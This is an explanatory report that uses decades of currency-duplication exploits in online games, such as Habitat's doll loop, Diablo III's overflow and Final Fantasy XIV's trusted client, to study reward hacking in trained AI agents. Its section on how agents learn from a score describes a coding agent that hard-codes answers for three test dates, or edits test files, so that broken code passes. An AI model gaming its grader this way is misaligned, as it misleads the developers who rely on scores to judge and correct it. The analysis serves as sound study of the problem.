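# What currency duplication exploits in virtual economies reveal about reward hacking

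## Game money, trained agents and reward

In August 2005, players of the online fantasy game EverQuest II used a software bug to copy the game's money, which increased the money supply by a fifth in about 24 hours, according to Slashdot's *Crackers Slam EQ2 Economy*. The players then tried to sell the copied money for real dollars on the game operator's own auction site.

A duplication exploit is a repeatable use of a software fault that leaves more currency or items in a game than its rules allow. Players have found such faults since the 1980s, when users of the online world Habitat discovered a way to multiply their money. In July 2026, the studio Embark was taking coins and items back from people who had used a copying glitch in its shooter Arc Raiders, according to GamesRadar+'s *Embark slaps Arc Raiders dupers with bans and drains their vaults*.

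Machine learning has a similar problem. Developers train AI agents by scoring their behaviour, and an agent sometimes gets a high score by doing something its developers did not want. Researchers call this reward hacking. This report is about what developers can learn about it from the decades that players have spent finding faults in game money.

### What game money is

Game money is a number in a database. *The In-game Economics of Ultima Online* (Simpson, 1999) describes how this worked in one of the first large online games, a medieval fantasy world that Simpson's employer, Origin Systems, ran for paying subscribers. A central computer, the server, held every character and item in one large database and changed that database according to the rules of the game. Old School RuneScape, a similar but later game, works in much the same way. *R v Andrew Lakeman* (2026), a Court of Appeal judgment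 in an English criminal case about stolen gold, explains that the game's publisher, Jagex, keeps a digital ledger on its servers. A player's gold pieces are the coded data in that ledger that assign a quantity to the player's account. When one player pays another 100 gold, the server lowers one number by 100 and raises another by 100. Because nothing physical moves, only the software keeps the two changes equal.

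A game creates money when it pays a player and destroys money when it charges one. Designers call the authorised ways of creating money faucets and the authorised ways of destroying it drains. *Astromech Stats* (Koster, 2004) describes the economy of Star Wars Galaxies, which Koster had helped to design. The game "minted" new credits at the faucets, chiefly as payment for missions, and deleted credits at the drains instead of returning them to a central bank. In Ultima Online, gold entered through the treasure that monsters carried and through purchases by software-controlled shopkeepers. It left when players bought goods or house deeds from those shopkeepers, and later also when players paid rent on automated sales stalls. Trade between players did not change the total amount of gold.

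Designers have to decide how much money each faucet adds to the game, and it is easy to get wrong. Ultima Online's shopkeepers at first had limited cash and had to turn a profit. Players practising tailoring or smithing sold them large quantities of goods that nobody wanted, and the shopkeepers went broke. Simpson reported that the designers eventually let the shopkeepers create new gold to buy the surplus. But they capped purchases at about ten items an hour so that players could not earn unlimited gold by leaving a script running to make and sell shirts.

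The money supply is all the currency held in a game at a given moment. Write M₀ for the money supply at the start of a month, F for the money that the faucets created during the month and D for the money that the drains destroyed. The money supply at the end of the month should then be

M₁ = M₀ + F − D

Copied money raises M₁ without appearing in F.

EVE Online, a game of space trade and warfare, had a money supply of about 2.5 quadrillion ISK, its currency, at the end of 2025, after growing 7.3% in the last quarter. These figures come from Nosy Gamer's *EVE Online's December 2025 Monthly Economic Report* (2026), a player's analysis of data that the operator publishes. Real accounts are also more complicated than the equation, because players take their money out of circulation when they stop playing and bring it back when they return. Over 2025, these departures and returns removed a net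 12.3% of the money supply that EVE Online had at the start of the year.

### Why players want it, and what extra money does

Game money buys better equipment, houses and access to harder parts of a game, but above all it saves time. A player who wants a magic sword can spend hours hunting for one or pay another player for theirs. The court in the Jagex case heard evidence of what players pay to save that time. Jagex sells players a bond, priced at £6 at the time, which they can trade to other players for gold. Earning the same gold by woodcutting, mining and similar tasks might take some 15 hours. Jagex forbids players to sell gold for real money outside the game, but they regularly do so through websites and chat groups, where the same amount then cost about £2.70, or 18 pence for each hour saved.

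Such sales are usually called real-money trading, and not every operator has fought them. In June 2005 Sony Online Entertainment, the company behind EverQuest II, opened its own auction site, Station Exchange, where subscribers could buy and sell characters, items and coin for dollars (Sony Online Entertainment, 2007). The copied money turned up there two months later. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Playing Dirty*, the economist Edward Castronova estimated the whole market in virtual goods at $200 million to $1 billion a year in the mid-2000s.

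A single hoard can also be valuable. Prosecutors in the Jagex case allege that an employee took about 705 billion gold pieces, with a trading value of £543,123, from 68 players' accounts. The allegation is of theft, not copying, but copied gold would sell for the same price because gold pieces are interchangeable. The Court of Appeal held that the gold is property that can be stolen, and the Supreme Court has since refused permission to appeal, as the law firm Wiggin's *From loot to litigation* notes.

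For everybody who does not have the copied money, the trouble is that prices tend to rise. Ludgate (2011), in *The F-Words Of MMOs*, illustrated the point with a society that owns 100 loaves of bread, nothing else, and 100 dollars. Each loaf costs a dollar. If somebody prints another 100 dollars, each loaf costs two, the printer can buy half of the bread, and everybody else's savings buy half as much as before. Economists write the general relation as

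M × V = P × Q

where M is the money supply, V is how often each unit of money changes hands in a given period, P is the average price and Q is the quantity of goods sold. If V and Q stay put, prices rise in proportion to money.

A growing money supply does not always raise prices. EVE Online's money supply was growing at the end of 2025, yet the game's *Monthly Economic Report* (2026) for February recorded mineral prices down about 52% over the year and ship prices down about 21%, with money changing hands more slowly. Games also have a limit on prices that real economies lack. Software-controlled shops often sell unlimited goods at fixed prices, so, as Ludgate pointed out, extra money cannot push the price of those goods above what the shop charges. Players instead spend the extra money on goods that only other players can supply, which affects the prices of rare items most.

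Large injections of money have still done serious damage. In Ultima Online's early months, a bug let players duplicate gold at will. By Simpson's account, estimates of the resulting inflation ranged from hundreds of thousands of times to millions of times, and players abandoned gold for barter and charity. In EverQuest II, a research team that included Castronova analysed 314 million transactions and found that prices on one server rose by more than 50% in five months, according to USC Annenberg's *How would a massive multiplayer game respond to an economic collapse?*. The researchers attributed the rise to an influx of money and to changes in the population, so money explains only part of it. Excess money also makes the game easier for players, and then duller, which Koster gave as the main reason for operators to watch the currency.

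### How an agent learns from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it does and adjusting the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. For example, developers might use it to train a coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands, to repair faulty software.

The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. In a language model, the policy consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which turn the text so far into a probability for each possible next piece of text. The developers set a task, such as fixing a function that converts dates incorrectly. The agent reads the code, tries some edits and stops. One complete attempt is called a rollout. Because the policy produces probabilities, rollouts on the same task usually differ, and developers commonly run several for each of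 many tasks.

A grader, which can be a person, another model or a program, then scores each rollout. Here it is a program that runs automated tests. Each test feeds a date to the repaired function and compares the output with the correct answer. The grader returns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

The reward feeds the update, the step in which the policy changes. Suppose the agent makes eight rollouts on the date problem and two of them pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each success stands 0.75 above the average and each failure 0.25 below it. The training program shifts the parameters a little, so that the actions in the two successful rollouts become more probable and the actions in the other six less so. For a common family of methods, called policy gradient methods, the contribution of one rollout is

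change in θ = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(rollout)

θ stands for the parameters, α is a small number that sets the step size, R is the reward and b is the average reward. The last term is the direction to move the parameters to make that rollout more likely under the policy π. An above-average reward moves the parameters in that direction, and a below-average reward moves them the opposite way. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy.

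R is a number in the formula and carries no information about how the agent earned it. Suppose the tests try only three dates. One of the two successful rollouts fixed the function. The other left the function broken and added a few lines that recognise those three dates and return the expected answers. Both earned a reward of 1, so the update treats them alike.

The developers wanted working code, but the grader measured passed tests. A proxy reward, such as passed tests, is a measurable score that developers use in training in place of what they want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists passed tests among several common proxies, along with user ratings, which stand in for helpful conversation, and benchmark scores, which stand in for competence.

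The reward channel is everything between what an agent does and the number used to train it. For the coding agent, it includes the test files, the program that runs them, the message reporting the result and the training system's record of the score. A fault at any of these points can give broken code a score of 1. For example, the tests may cover too few dates, as above, or the agent may have permission to edit the test files. The stored score is like a player's gold in that both are numbers in a computer's records, which the software is supposed to raise only for the right reasons.

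### Three inferences from games to agents

Someone who knows the history of game money might expect three things of trained agents. Any of them could be true without the others, so it helps to name them separately.

Ultima Online had hundreds of thousands of subscribers playing around the clock between them, and Simpson thought this alone ensured that they would find bugs quickly. He contrasted 100,000 players with what was often a single programmer who understood the code well enough to fix it. Training also involves many attempts, so the search inference is that, given enough rollouts, an agent will eventually find a fault in the reward channel if its actions can reach it. This assumes that rollouts vary as usefully as players do, because repeating the same attempt doesn't widen the search.

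The spread inference is that once somebody has found a fault, payoff turns the rare discovery into common practice among agents, as it does among players. Fan websites could carry news of a gold-copying trick to every Ultima Online subscriber within hours, and people used the trick because gold was valuable. In training, the update could replace both the news and the motive by making whatever scored above average more probable next time. The inference assumes that reward acts on an agent as gold acts on a player. That assumption needs examining, because a player holds gold, knows what it will buy and can decide to look for more, whereas the coding agent in the example receives nothing it can keep or spend. The training program uses the reward to change the agent's parameters.

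The defence inference is that developers could protect a reward channel with the methods game operators have used against copied money, if the two problems are alike in the right ways. Operators have compared the money supply with the records of faucets and drains, rewritten the code that moves money, restored saved copies of the database and taken copied money out of players' accounts. For each method to work, the reward channel needs a counterpart to whatever made that method effective in a game. Comparing the money supply with the records, for example, depends on the operator knowing how much money there should be, and a developer would need some comparable knowledge of how much reward an agent's work should have earned.

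## What counts as duplicating a currency

From one day t to the next, a game's money supply M should change only by what its faucets create, F, and what its drains destroy, D:

M(t+1) = M(t) + F(t) − D(t)

A duplication is an increase in the money supply, M, that no authorised faucet or drain accounts for. Suppose a game holds 1,000,000 gold on Monday morning. Monsters and shopkeepers pay players 50,000 during the day, and players spend 30,000 in the shops. On Tuesday morning there should be 1,020,000 gold. If the operator counts 1,220,000, then 200,000 gold is unaccounted for. Comparing the counted supply with the calculated one is a conservation check. An operator who finds a gap still has to rule out an authorised faucet that somebody forgot to log, because gold that the rules authorise isn't duplicated, even if it is missing from the records.

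A faucet is "authorised" if the designers built that operation to create money, and it stays authorised at whatever amount they set, even an unwise one. A broader definition that covered everything the software does would include the copying itself, and a narrower one that covered only what the designers would approve of on reflection would make every badly chosen price a duplication. Duplicated money comes from a faucet that pays more than its setting, or from an operation that should leave the total unchanged. In Ultima Online, for instance, walking across certain invisible borders was not meant to create gold. But according to Ultima Codex's *Tim Cotten on The Time the “Ultima Online” Team Burned Down Dupers’ Houses* (2022), it made one server send a copy of the character to another and then destroy the original, and bugs in this step could leave two copies.

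Items need their own balance equations, because an operator who counts only gold would miss a copied item. A player who copies a sword leaves the money supply unchanged. If the player then sells both swords to a shopkeeper, the gold enters through an authorised faucet and the gold accounts balance, even though one of the swords was a copy.

### Farming, generous faucets and theft

Many players get rich without duplicating anything. Farming, for example, means repeating a paid activity such as killing monsters. One member of a gold-farming team told IEEE Spectrum that he killed monsters for dozens of hours and could produce $1,000 worth of gold an hour, for which his employer paid him $15. Money earned by farming belongs in F, however large the sum.

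The same is true when designers let a faucet release too much currency. In *The evolution of UO's economy*, Koster called Ultima Online "radically subsidized" after the operator added Trammel, a version of the game world where players could not freely attack one another. He objected to "flooding the game with gold" and also counted the shopkeepers' purchases of unwanted goods as a subsidy. F is larger than it should be in this case, but the equation still balances.

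Theft, like trade between players, moves money without creating it, but a thief can add to the money supply by pawning stolen goods. This happened in Habitat, the online world that Lucasfilm built for the Commodore 64 home computer. A minister opened a church there and decorated it with flowers. Farmer (1988) recalled in *Habitat Anecdotes* that whenever the minister logged off, someone stole the flowers and pawned them, until Farmer put a lock on the door. Pawning the flowers created money, but through a machine that the designers had built to pay for objects, so this was not duplication either.

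### Dolls and crystal balls

Farmer, Habitat's lead programmer and first operator, republished his 1988 paper in April 2026 after finding it in an old software archive. The paper's best-known episode is a useful test of the definition.

Habitat's currency was the token. New players received 2,000 tokens, and 100 more on each day they logged in. They could also win prizes, or visit a tree that gave each player 100 tokens once. Vending machines called Vendroids sold objects, which they made from nothing, and pawn machines bought objects back. Buying from a Vendroid destroyed tokens, and selling to a pawn machine created them.

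The designers let each Vendroid have its own prices, so a widget might cost a little less in one shop than in another. During an early test, two Vendroids on opposite sides of town sold goods for less than a pawn machine paid. Dolls cost 75 tokens and pawned for 100, while crystal balls cost 18,000 and pawned for 30,000. Several players noticed this. They bought boxes to carry the dolls in, spent all their money on dolls, walked across town to pawn them and went back for more.

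Each round trip with dolls multiplied a player's money by 100/75, or 4/3. Ignoring any limit on how much a player could carry, a newcomer's 2,000 tokens become

2,000 × (4/3)ⁿ

after n trips. That is about 14,980 after seven trips and 19,980 after eight, enough for a crystal ball. Players can't buy a fraction of a doll, but eight trips still suffice. The total then comes to 19,725 tokens, and the player has bought 709 dolls along the way, 197 of them on the last trip. Real players could carry far fewer at once, which helps explain why the work took many hours.

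Crystal balls were quicker, at 12,000 tokens of profit each. A player with 19,725 tokens could pass 100,000 by trading seven balls over four more trips. By morning at least three people had between 100,000 and 500,000 tokens, and the token supply had risen fivefold. A few players could do this because the economy was small. If three of them made 100,000 each, the supply beforehand was only about 75,000 tokens, less than the opening balances of 40 newcomers.

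The players had found a price loop, a sequence of permitted purchases and sales that ends with more money than it began with. This was not duplication, because the equation still held. Each doll added 75 tokens to D and 100 to F, so M rose by 25. The fivefold rise was the sum of many such gains.

The mistake in Habitat lay in the relation between two prices. A Vendroid could reasonably sell dolls for 75 tokens, and a pawn machine could reasonably pay 100 if dolls cost 120. *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat*, which Farmer wrote with his colleague Chip Morningstar, calls the episode "a bug in our world database" and explains that pawn machines were supposed to buy at a discount, so one could argue that the high pawn prices were never authorised. But both machines did what their settings required. When money is copied, an investigator can identify the operation that went wrong and the coins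 that should not exist, but Habitat had no such operation, and the designers only had to change the prices.

A conservation check would have found nothing wrong in Habitat. The operators noticed the problem because their daily status report showed a jump in the money supply. If the loop had created money more slowly, they might have mistaken it for ordinary growth.

### Cloth and bandages

A case from Ultima Online is harder to classify. In late November 2003, its operator changed how shopkeepers set prices. According to Ultima Online's *Publish 21 Updates & Bug Fixes* (2003), shopkeepers would now buy most stackable goods for one gold less than they charged for them. Each shopkeeper's price rose by one gold for every 1,000 units players bought from that shopkeeper and fell by one gold for every 1,000 they sold.

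Under this rule, a player who buys cloth and sells it back to the same shop loses a gold piece on each unit, so the doll trick would fail. Yet within days some players had made a few hundred million gold, according to the writer Julian Dibbell's weblog Play Money, quoted in Slashdot's *Ultima Online Patch Introduces Economy-Wrecking Bug?* (2003). One player reportedly claimed more than 700 million on a single server, worth nearly $10,000 at the auction prices of the time. The operator fixed the fault on 5 December.

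A Slashdot reader, who began with "If I understood correctly", wrote that players bought cloth from shopkeepers, cut it into bandages with scissors and sold the bandages to shopkeepers. *Julian Dibbell's Guide to Gold Farming*, a PopMatters review of the book Dibbell made from his weblog, gives better support for this outline. It lists making bandages from cloth among the riskless, repetitive activities that gold farmers automated in Ultima Online, but does not tie the activity to the November update.

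Such a loop could survive the new rule, as some illustrative prices show. In Ultima Online's 1998 patch notes, a bolt of cloth is 50 yards long and costs about 50 gold. Suppose that a yard makes one bandage, and that shopkeepers sell bandages for 3 gold each and so, under that rule, buy them for 2. A player could then turn 50 gold of cloth into bandages that sell for 100 gold. Prices may have been different in 2003, but the one-gold gap applied to each good separately and didn't limit the difference between the prices of cloth and bandages. To prevent the loop, designers would need a rule relating the prices of all the goods that players can convert into one another.

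The designers also had a reason to let finished goods sell for more than their materials. In a real market a carpenter can lose money on a badly chosen product, but players expected their labour to pay, and Koster recalled that they would report a loss as a bug. Habitat's doll traders, by contrast, had made a profit and reported nothing. Strictly, a cook who buys a raw chicken for one gold piece and sells it boiled for two has also completed a price loop. The designers could tolerate that as a modest wage while players cooked one chicken at a time, but Richard Thurman, a gold farmer who ran 30 computers, told IEEE Spectrum that his software cooked as many as 500 at a time.

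It is less certain that all the gold of late 2003 came from a price loop. At a profit of one gold per bandage, making 700 million gold would require selling 700 million bandages. Shopkeepers would accept up to 500 in one transaction, so this would take at least 1.4 million sales, or more than two a second for a week, and each shopkeeper's price would have been falling throughout. Automation makes the figure more plausible, since Thurman's computers eventually earned as much as 2 million gold in 15 minutes, a rate that would reach 700 million in under four days. A bigger profit on each bandage would also reduce the number of sales needed.

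Alternatively, the shops may have been paying the wrong sums. A week after the fix, Ultima Online's *Publish 22 12th December* (2003) announced that shopkeepers would now pay "the proper amount of gold for large transactions". The announcement doesn't link this repair to the bandages or indicate whether shopkeepers had been paying too much or too little. If they had been overpaying, the excess over the listed price was duplicated gold, even though it came from an ordinary shop. But the method players described needs only permitted purchases and sales, so it is a price loop.

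### Whether using a price loop is cheating

On the morning after the doll trading, Farmer looked at the record for most tokens, then searched for a bug report and found none. "They Cheated!" he wrote of his reaction. "And they didn't report it in a bug report!" He messaged the two newest rich players to ask how they had made so much money overnight. The reply was "I got it fair and square!", and they refused to explain how. After much pleading, the players explained, and the staff corrected the prices.

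The players had a good case. They had bought at the posted price in one place and sold at the posted price in another. The designers had deliberately made prices differ between shops, which invites people to trade between them, and had imposed very few rules on the world. Postrel, in *Learning from Habitat*, calls the players "arbitrageurs", the usual word for people who profit by buying in one market and selling in another. Morningstar, whom she interviewed, put the responsibility on designers like himself, who naively believe that their rules have no holes.

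But a pawnshop that always pays more for dolls than the shop across town charges is an obvious mistake, and players who walked between the two for hours had plenty of time to notice. They were also taking part in a test, which was partly meant for finding and reporting mistakes. Their new tokens reduced the value of everyone else's. Some players could also more easily spend a night carrying dolls. In Habitat's paid test, customers paid eight cents a minute, while people with free accounts stayed on for hours to gain wealth and status. Farmer connected this advantage with the doll trading.

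The players' refusal to explain is weak evidence of guilt, because they did not know that the character questioning them belonged to the operator. As far as they could tell, they were keeping a trade secret from a rival. Farmer later faulted himself for losing his temper and for mixing his two roles. The players' failure to report the bug is stronger evidence, since any player could have sent a report.

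Other players seem to have been forgiving. The newly rich players paid for treasure hunts that many people enjoyed. The organiser of the scheme ran for sheriff, and at the public debate Farmer asked anonymously why anyone should vote for a candidate who had raised his campaign funds so "UNUSUALLY". Much mud-slinging followed, and the organiser won by a landslide.

Readers of Slashdot had a similar argument in 2003 about Ultima Online. One compared players who profited to someone who does very well on the stock market, and doubted that the operator should take the money back. Another answered that if a cash machine gives a customer $200 instead of the $20 requested, the bank will recover the extra $180. These comparisons fit different faults. A cash machine that pays out more than it deducts breaks the bank's accounts, as duplication breaks a game's. A third reader's example is closer to a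 price loop. Currency traders sometimes find exchange rates that let them convert money in a circle and finish with more than they started with, even though each bank paid exactly the rate it offered.

Someone who uses a price loop can therefore say that the other party offered the deal, while someone who copies gold can't, but that difference alone doesn't settle who is to blame. A player might duplicate something by accident while crossing a server border, or run a price loop knowing that the operator would stop it. Blame in these cases depends on intent, meaning whether the player understood that it was a mistake, and then repeated it, hid it or reported it. It is hard to infer intent from what a player owns. PC Gamer's *Ultima Online's devs once identified item dupers en masse* reports that when staff were deciding whom to ban for copying items, the customer service team asked how many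 copies a player had to hold. This was difficult to decide because the copiers had sold their goods to innocent people.

Written rules settle the narrower question of what the operator may punish. In the fantasy game Asheron's Call, players found a bug that made enchantments on weapons and armour permanent, and some sold the service to others. In *BANNED FROM UO?*, lietgardis, a critic of the game's operator, complained that players there were not at fault for exploiting a bug even "with perfect knowledge" of what they were doing. Ultima Online's operator was stricter. WCNews' *'Dirty Money' Erased From Ultima Online* reported that in 2006 the operator banned almost 200 accounts and removed 15 trillion gold from the game, but also gave legitimate players caught up in the purge instructions for finding their money.

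A rule may also forbid something other than the loop itself. Ultima Online allowed players to cook and sell chickens, but Thurman risked losing his accounts because he had automated the work. Habitat's doll traders broke no rule. Whether they cheated depends on what they knew and on whether testers are obliged to report what they find to the people running the test.

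## The software faults that let players copy money

Habitat's doll traders exploited badly chosen prices, but copying money requires a programming mistake. The same few mistakes have appeared in many games. Most also occur outside games, because a game server moves gold between players much as a bank's computer moves money between accounts.

### A trade that stops halfway

Suppose Ann has 500 gold, Ben has 100, and Ann pays Ben 400. The server calculates the new balances in memory and then copies them to disk. It saves Ben's new balance of 500 but crashes before saving Ann's new balance of 100. The crash erases the server's memory, so when it restarts, it loads the balances on disk. Ben has 500 gold, and so does Ann, because her last saved balance was from before the payment. Together they had 600 gold and now have 1,000.

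If the server had saved Ann's balance first, the crash would have left each of them with 100, and 400 gold would have vanished. So the fault alone doesn't favour players. They profit from it once they can influence when the server stops or which balance it saves first, because they can then repeat the outcome that gives them extra gold.

The remedy is an atomic transaction, a group of changes to stored data that either all take effect or all fail. Database software has offered these for decades, but they are slow. *Database Research Opportunities in Computer Games* (White, Koch and colleagues, 2007) reported that large online games struggled to get much more than 500 transactions a second out of commercial databases, and that adding machines didn't raise the rate. Most games therefore handled changes in memory and wrote them to the database only periodically.

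One compromise is to handle the most important actions most carefully. Zhang (2010), in *Persistent Transaction Models for Massively Multiplayer Online Games*, proposed that a game need not save the direction a character faces and can save its position approximately. A trade between players needs the strictest treatment, in which the saved copies change together with the live ones.

For moderately important actions, such as picking up an item, Zhang gave each object a version number and stored a description of the whole action with each saved change. If a game treated Ann's payment this way, Ben's saved record would include a note that Ann had paid him 400. After a restart, the server would find that Ann's record was one version behind, look up the payment and subtract the 400.

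Players of Old School RuneScape have made money by crashing the game's servers. Jagex's *A Message Regarding Bug Abuse* (2021) announced bans for a player who made videos about the game. The player had crashed worlds, the separate servers on which the game runs, to duplicate items and wealth for sale. An associate had also crashed worlds and had repeatedly collected the same rewards, such as quest rewards. That year Jagex banned at least 14 of the first player's accounts and 48 of the associate's.

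Jagex did not explain how a crash produced copies. A half-saved trade could have produced them. The repeated rewards would make sense if the server had saved the reward but not the quest's completion. Both explanations are guesses, though they fit what Jagex described.

A transfer can also go wrong without a crash, as it did when characters crossed Ultima Online's server borders.

### Two requests at once

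A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on the order or timing of overlapping operations. *ACIDRain* (Warszawski and Bailis, 2017) illustrated it with a bank account that holds $100 and receives two simultaneous requests, each to withdraw $99.

1. The first request reads the balance, which is $100.
2. The second request reads the balance, which is still $100.
3. The first request finds that $100 is enough, pays out $99 and records a new balance of $1.
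4. The second request, still using the $100 it read earlier, also pays out $99 and records a balance of $1.

The customer now has $198 in cash and $1 in the account. If the first request had finished before the second began, the second would have failed because the account held only $1.

Making each withdrawal atomic does not always solve this, because both withdrawals can start from the same $100 and run to completion. The database also has to isolate them, for example by locking the balance so that the second request can't read it until the first has finished. As Warszawski and Bailis pointed out, many databases provide only weak isolation unless the programmer asks for more, and some don't offer the strongest kind.

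Game code has many similar gaps between checking something and acting on it. In *Better Scripts, Better Games*, White, Koch and colleagues (2008) called managing players' inventories "notoriously problematic" because objects get lost or duplicated. In their example, a short script checks whether a backpack has room for an item and then puts the item in. If another item arrives between those two steps, the backpack ends up too full. Locks would prevent this, but they slow the game and are easy to misuse, particularly for the designers who write many of these scripts and often have little programming experience.

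The website Neopets, where people keep cartoon pets and trade items for a currency called Neopoints, probably had a race condition in 2014. The software company JumpStart bought the site that March and took it offline for two days in September to move it to new servers. The site came back "a bit glitchy", according to noileh's *The Book of Ages*, a chronicle of the game. In *What is Neopets?*, Irpan (2018) recalled that the site lagged horribly during the changeover and that a few users found they could duplicate items by sending requests fast enough. A fault that depends on the speed of requests is very likely a race condition, though Irpan did not examine the server's code.

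The lag would have helped the players. Suppose a server normally takes a hundredth of a second between reading a record and updating it, and a player's script sends 20 requests a second. Each request finishes before the next arrives, so each one reads the updated record. If lag stretches the gap to two seconds, about 40 requests can read the old record before the first one updates it.

Some Neopets users seem to have hoped to copy items quietly. Others, whom Irpan calls trolls, offered copies of some of the most valuable items at very low prices, which made the fault obvious to everybody. Then people released scripts that automated the copying. According to Irpan, the operator fixed the fault four days later.

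The operator banned abusers, removed the obvious duplicates and warned that anybody who exploited the glitch might lose their account, but it did not restore an earlier version of the site. Copies that had passed through several owners were hard to recognise, and appealing a ban could take months, so people were afraid to buy expensive items for several months. A weapon called the Super Attack Pea, once worth more than a billion Neopoints, cost about a quarter of that in 2018. Irpan thought some copies were still in circulation, although he also described later game changes that made other expensive items cheaper.

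Race conditions have cost people real money too. In March 2014 an attacker sent thousands of simultaneous requests to Flexcoin, a Bitcoin exchange, and moved coins between accounts before the balances updated. The exchange lost all the bitcoins it held and closed.

Warszawski and Bailis then examined 12 widely used programs for running online shops and found 22 faults of this kind. In three of the programs, a customer could spend a single gift card any number of times. They argued that such faults survive because most shops handle few purchases at once, so the bad timing rarely happens until somebody causes it deliberately. In *RACEDB*, Chen, Kwon and Lee (2025) found 39 race conditions in 14 web applications, 18 of them previously unknown.

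### A number too large for its storage

Computers usually store a whole number in a fixed number of bits. With 32 bits there are 2³² = 4,294,967,296 possible values, and a count that goes past the last one starts again from the first. Programmers call this overflow. The podcast Darknet Diaries compares it to a clock, which shows a larger number, 12:59, when you take one minute away from 1:00. A hacker whom the podcast calls Manfred found overflows in almost every game he tried.

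The best-documented case is Diablo III, a fantasy action game made by Blizzard, which had an auction house where players could sell each other gold and items for real money. Sellers had to offer gold in stacks of 1 million until 7 May 2013, when patch 1.0.8 raised the stack size to 10 million in the Americas.

Game Developer reprinted a Reddit user's explanation of what happened next, taken from a video. A player listed 600 of the new stacks at $0.39 each, which came to $234 and stayed under the auction house's limit of $250. The listing contained 6,000,000,000 gold. The code that took this gold from the seller could not hold such a large number, and kept only what was left after subtracting 2³²:

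6,000,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = 1,705,032,704

The seller's balance therefore fell by about 1.7 billion. The seller then cancelled the auction and the game returned the full 6 billion, so the gain from one cycle was

6,000,000,000 − 1,705,032,704 = 4,294,967,296

A player who started with 6 billion gold had about 10.3 billion after one cycle and 14.6 billion after two. International Business Times' *Glitch Nets Diablo III Players Trillions in Digital Gold* reported that the game would deduct at most 1.7 billion however much a player listed, but that is the deduction for a listing of 6 billion. For a listing of 5 billion, the same arithmetic gives a deduction of about 705 million.

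The totals that players reached are less certain. Game Developer mentions a total of 420 billion gold, which would take just under 100 cycles. According to a forum post that International Business Times cited, one player accumulated 371 trillion. At 4.29 billion per cycle, that would take about 86,000 cycles, or one every second for 24 hours, but Blizzard fixed the bug within the day. Unless the figure is wrong, the player must have listed far more gold at once or run many auctions at the same time.

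The old stack size had kept sellers from triggering the fault. At 39 cents a stack, a seller could fit 641 stacks under the $250 limit. That was 641 million gold before the patch and 6.41 billion after it, and only the second figure is too big for 32 bits. A reader commenting on Kotaku's *How A Loophole And Giant Numbers Broke Diablo III's Economy* guessed that whoever changed the stack size did not know about a limit elsewhere in the code, which is consistent with these figures. There would have been no reason to include such a large sum in automated tests written for the old stacks.

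Volunteers tested the patch on a public test server for a few weeks before its release. But according to Game Developer, Blizzard added the new stack size at the last minute, and the volunteers never tested it. Once the patch was live, a popular streamer demonstrated the trick and others followed.

Other players reported the duplication. Blizzard closed the auction houses in the Americas, suspended trading in gold and released a fix the same day, according to a statement by the game's production director, John Hight, in PureDiablo's *Blizzard’s Official Statement on Diablo 3 Auction House Duping*. The auction houses stayed shut while staff checked every transaction since the patch. The review was still under way on Thursday morning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Diablo 3 Auction Houses Down At Least Another 24 Hours*. Hight's statement, which Engadget's *Proceeds from Diablo III auction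 house exploit to be donated to charity* (2013) dates to late on Friday, also announced that the auction houses were open again. The closure probably lasted closer to three days than the figure of about five that Kotaku reported.

Some players wanted a rollback, which means restoring the whole game to an earlier saved copy. Blizzard considered this but decided against it because everyone in the region would have lost their progress since the patch. Blizzard counted 415 players who had used the bug for personal gain. Instead of rolling back the game, it banned some of them, restored others' accounts to their state before the patch, and locked the accounts of collaborators who were holding gold for them.

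By Friday, Blizzard had recovered more than 85% of the excess gold from the accounts involved. Other players kept their purchases and earnings. The company promised to donate the proceeds of the offenders' auctions, including its own fees, to a children's hospital charity.

The fault probably made the copied gold easier to trace. The excess from each cancelled auction depended on the size of the listing, so a company that had logged its auctions could work out how much each player had copied. The Kotaku reader, who had once worked on this kind of recovery, described taking the copied amount from the offender's balance. If the offender had already spent it, the reader would trace the payments and reverse as few as possible. Another reader doubted that this was possible once gold had changed hands thousands of times. Blizzard did not publish its method, but its recovery of 85% in three days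 suggests that most of the gold hadn't changed hands many times before trading stopped.

### Trusting the player's own machine

An online game runs as two programs. The client, on the player's computer, draws the world and sends the player's commands to the server, which decides what happens. Players control their own computers, so they can alter the client or the messages it sends. In *How to hack an MMO*, Koster repeats an old warning among designers: "The client is in the hands of the enemy." By 2007, according to White and colleagues, modern online games never let the client decide what happens when a player interacts with a game object.

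In practice, servers accept some of what the client reports. Koster explains that a client tracks a character's movements in much finer detail than the server does, so the server applies a rough test, such as whether anyone could have moved that far in that time. The server doesn't need to be this lenient about gold, because it can calculate the amounts itself.

Final Fantasy XIV, an online game from Square Enix, broke this rule after its relaunch in August 2013. According to *MMO databases don't need integrity checks!* (2013), a thread on The Daily WTF's programmers' forum, the server accepted whatever the client reported about a character's experience or the amount of gil, the game's currency, that a player held. The server also let the client change the number that identified an item's type, so a player could turn a cheap item into a valuable one.

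Siliconera's *Final Fantasy XIV Had A Major But Quiet Hiccup Some Time Ago* reports that players turned Hi-Potions, a common healing item, into the best source of money in the game. A forum poster found this harder to excuse than ordinary movement cheats. Characters move, so a server has to accept some reports of new positions, but the game had no legitimate way to turn one item into another. The swap also left the total number of items unchanged, so an operator would have had to count each type separately to notice it.

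The fix probably came slightly before "earlier in October", the date Siliconera gives. On 1 October 2013, Square Enix posted a notice, which Sekkerhund (2013) copied to a players' forum the next day in *Launcher Note*. In it, the company said that recent maintenance had already introduced countermeasures against cheats that produced gil and items, and that on 28 September it had acted against 568 accounts and frozen about 367.7 billion gil. Players were therefore almost certainly using the exploit in September, within weeks of the relaunch.

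The notice does not describe the exploit, and some of the frozen gil may have come from other kinds of cheating. But The Daily WTF mentions a banned player who had given himself more than 200 billion gil, in a game where a few million made a player rich. If his gil was part of the frozen total, it made up more than half.

The Nosy Gamer valued the frozen gil at between $2.5 million and $4.2 million. The lower figure uses the lowest price that 14 unauthorised sellers were asking on 27 September, $6.77 per million gil, and the higher figure uses the median, $11.46. Selling so much gil would have driven the price down, so anyone selling it would surely have earned less.

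### Moving many things in one request

Prosperous Universe is an online game about running a company in space. In *Under Attack*, Michi, one of its developers, describes discovering a fault in May 2026. While investigating someone who was running more than ten extra accounts, Michi noticed that one account had far more fuel in a ship's tank than should have been possible. Players could create almost unlimited fuel by using a feature for transferring several materials at once.

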